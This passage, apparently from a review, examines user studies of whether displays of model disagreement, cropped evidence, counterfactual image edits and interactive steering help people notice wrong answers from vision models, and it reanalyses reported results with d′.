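Another way to warn users about possible errors is to collect several answers and show where they differ. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) presents a design for blind and low-vision users that combines descriptions by GPT, Gemini and Claude models. For example, a combined description might give a coffee table "a marble (56%) or glass" top, while two white chairs appear in every model's description. Fifteen people tried versions that showed the agreement in words, as percentages, or by naming the models.

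Such displays could also make people trust errors that all the models share. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 participants judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that used photographs and specifications. By design, the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two sources agreed. Participants followed the advice more often when they could see that the sources agreed, but seeing a conflict didn't change their decisions. Agreement is usually more informative than in this experiment, but a display meant to expose errors is less useful if people ignore the conflicts it shows.

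Cropped evidence differs in giving viewers something to check. In *SIEVES* (2026), a program does the checking. Its training labels are based on whether the part of the image that a model has cropped out is sufficient to support the answer, and whether the answer matches what is visible there. Checking for a match would catch the error in the truck example if the checker knew enough about trucks, but a heatmap's position can only help show whether the model used a sufficient part of the image.

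People could ask the same two questions, but tests of visual evidence with people often ask only the first. In *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (2025), 20 participants judged whether a blue circle marked the region described in a step of a VLM's reasoning and whether the circle helped them interpret the step, but they were not looking for wrong answers.

### Changing the image

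A heatmap suggests what an answer depended on, but viewers can learn this more directly by seeing how the answer changes when part of the picture is removed. Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits*, used an image generator to remove an object and fill in the background. In one example, a VQA model correctly identifies the sport in a picture as tennis, but answers "baseball" when the racket is removed, even though the edit adds nothing that suggests baseball.

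In the first experiment, people saw the model's answer to the original picture and predicted whether it would change after an edit. Those who had already seen two other edits, with the model's answers, were right 67.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for those who hadn't (averaging cases where the answer changed and cases where it didn't). This shows that people learned something about the model's behaviour, but an answer can change for good reasons, so predicting a change isn't the same as noticing a wrong answer.

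The second experiment tests more directly whether people can notice wrong answers. After seeing the model's answer to a question about one picture, people predicted whether it would answer the same question correctly for a different, real picture. Before predicting, some groups also saw two examples of the model's answers. To make edited examples, the experimenters removed one region of high attention and one of low attention, identified from either records of human attention or the model's own attention map.

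| Examples shown | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong | d′ (own arithmetic) | $c$ (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.42% | 45.60% | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Random pictures and questions | 78.26% | 46.30% | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Edits guided by human attention | 73.14% | 54.48% | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Edits guided by the model's attention | 77.16% | 42.81% | 0.56 | 0.46 |
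| Real pictures with a different answer | 85.88% | 43.84% | 0.92 | 0.61 |

Alipour and colleagues conclude that edits guided by human attention work better than random examples. When the model was wrong, people who saw the edits predicted this eight points more accurately. But d′ was nearly the same (0.73 against 0.69), and the margin of error would be about 0.1 even if all predictions were independent. The edits mostly made people more ready to expect a failure, perhaps because they had just seen the model give strange answers to edited images.

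Edits guided by the model's own attention helped people less than random examples did, and people who saw these edits caught fewer errors than people who saw no examples. The model was very similar to the one in Ray's study, whose standard attention maps agreed poorly with human attention. The "high attention" region may often have contained nothing relevant to the question, in which case removing it would have taught people little. This makes the method harder to automate, because human attention records exist for few pictures.

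Showing people real pictures with a different answer gave the highest d′, but only because they judged the model's right answers more accurately. The model was also right in 64% of the cases this group judged, compared with about 53% for the other groups, so the groups' results are only roughly comparable.

### Steering the model

The most interactive design lets people choose which parts of an image the model uses. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) presents CHM-Corr++, a tool built around a classifier for 200 kinds of bird. The classifier finds the 50 training pictures most similar to the new one, compares small patches of the bird with matching patches in those pictures, and picks a label. Users can select which patches it compares from a 7 × 7 grid and see the new label and the matching pictures. In one case, the classifier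 labelled a cardinal a summer tanager when it compared only patches of the body. The label changed to "cardinal" once a user added the beak.

Eighteen people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about whether the classifier's original label was correct.

The original label was wrong in about half the cases, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. For 560 decisions, people saw a fixed explanation with matching patches from five training pictures. For the other 840, they could also steer the classifier, and did so about twice per picture.

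| | Fixed explanation | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all cases | 72.68% | 73.57% |
| Right labels accepted | 85.21% | 86.79% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 60.13% | 59.39% |
| d′ (own arithmetic) | 1.30 | 1.35 |

Steering made no significant difference, and people rejected slightly fewer wrong labels with it. This is consistent with Alipour's first VQA study, where redrawing the attention map raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. Every group saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the matching patches helped.

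Nguyen and colleagues also split the results by how the label changed after steering. People accepted a right label 91% of the time when it stayed the same and 75% of the time when it changed. They rejected a wrong label only 53% of the time when it stayed the same, 62% when it changed to another wrong label, and 65% when it changed to the right one. People seem to have taken a stable label as a sign that it was correct, much as viewers of heatmaps take a highlight in the right place as a sign that the answer is right.

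This rule is better supported than the one about heatmaps. The percentages imply that the original label stayed the same in roughly three quarters of the cases where it was right, but in between 28% and 47% of those where it was wrong. A changed label was therefore a useful warning, though people who had already compared the bird with the training pictures may have learned little more from it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the birds were mostly large and centred, so the classifier rarely needed help finding them. Steering might be more useful in cluttered scenes, where a model can easily use the wrong part of the picture.
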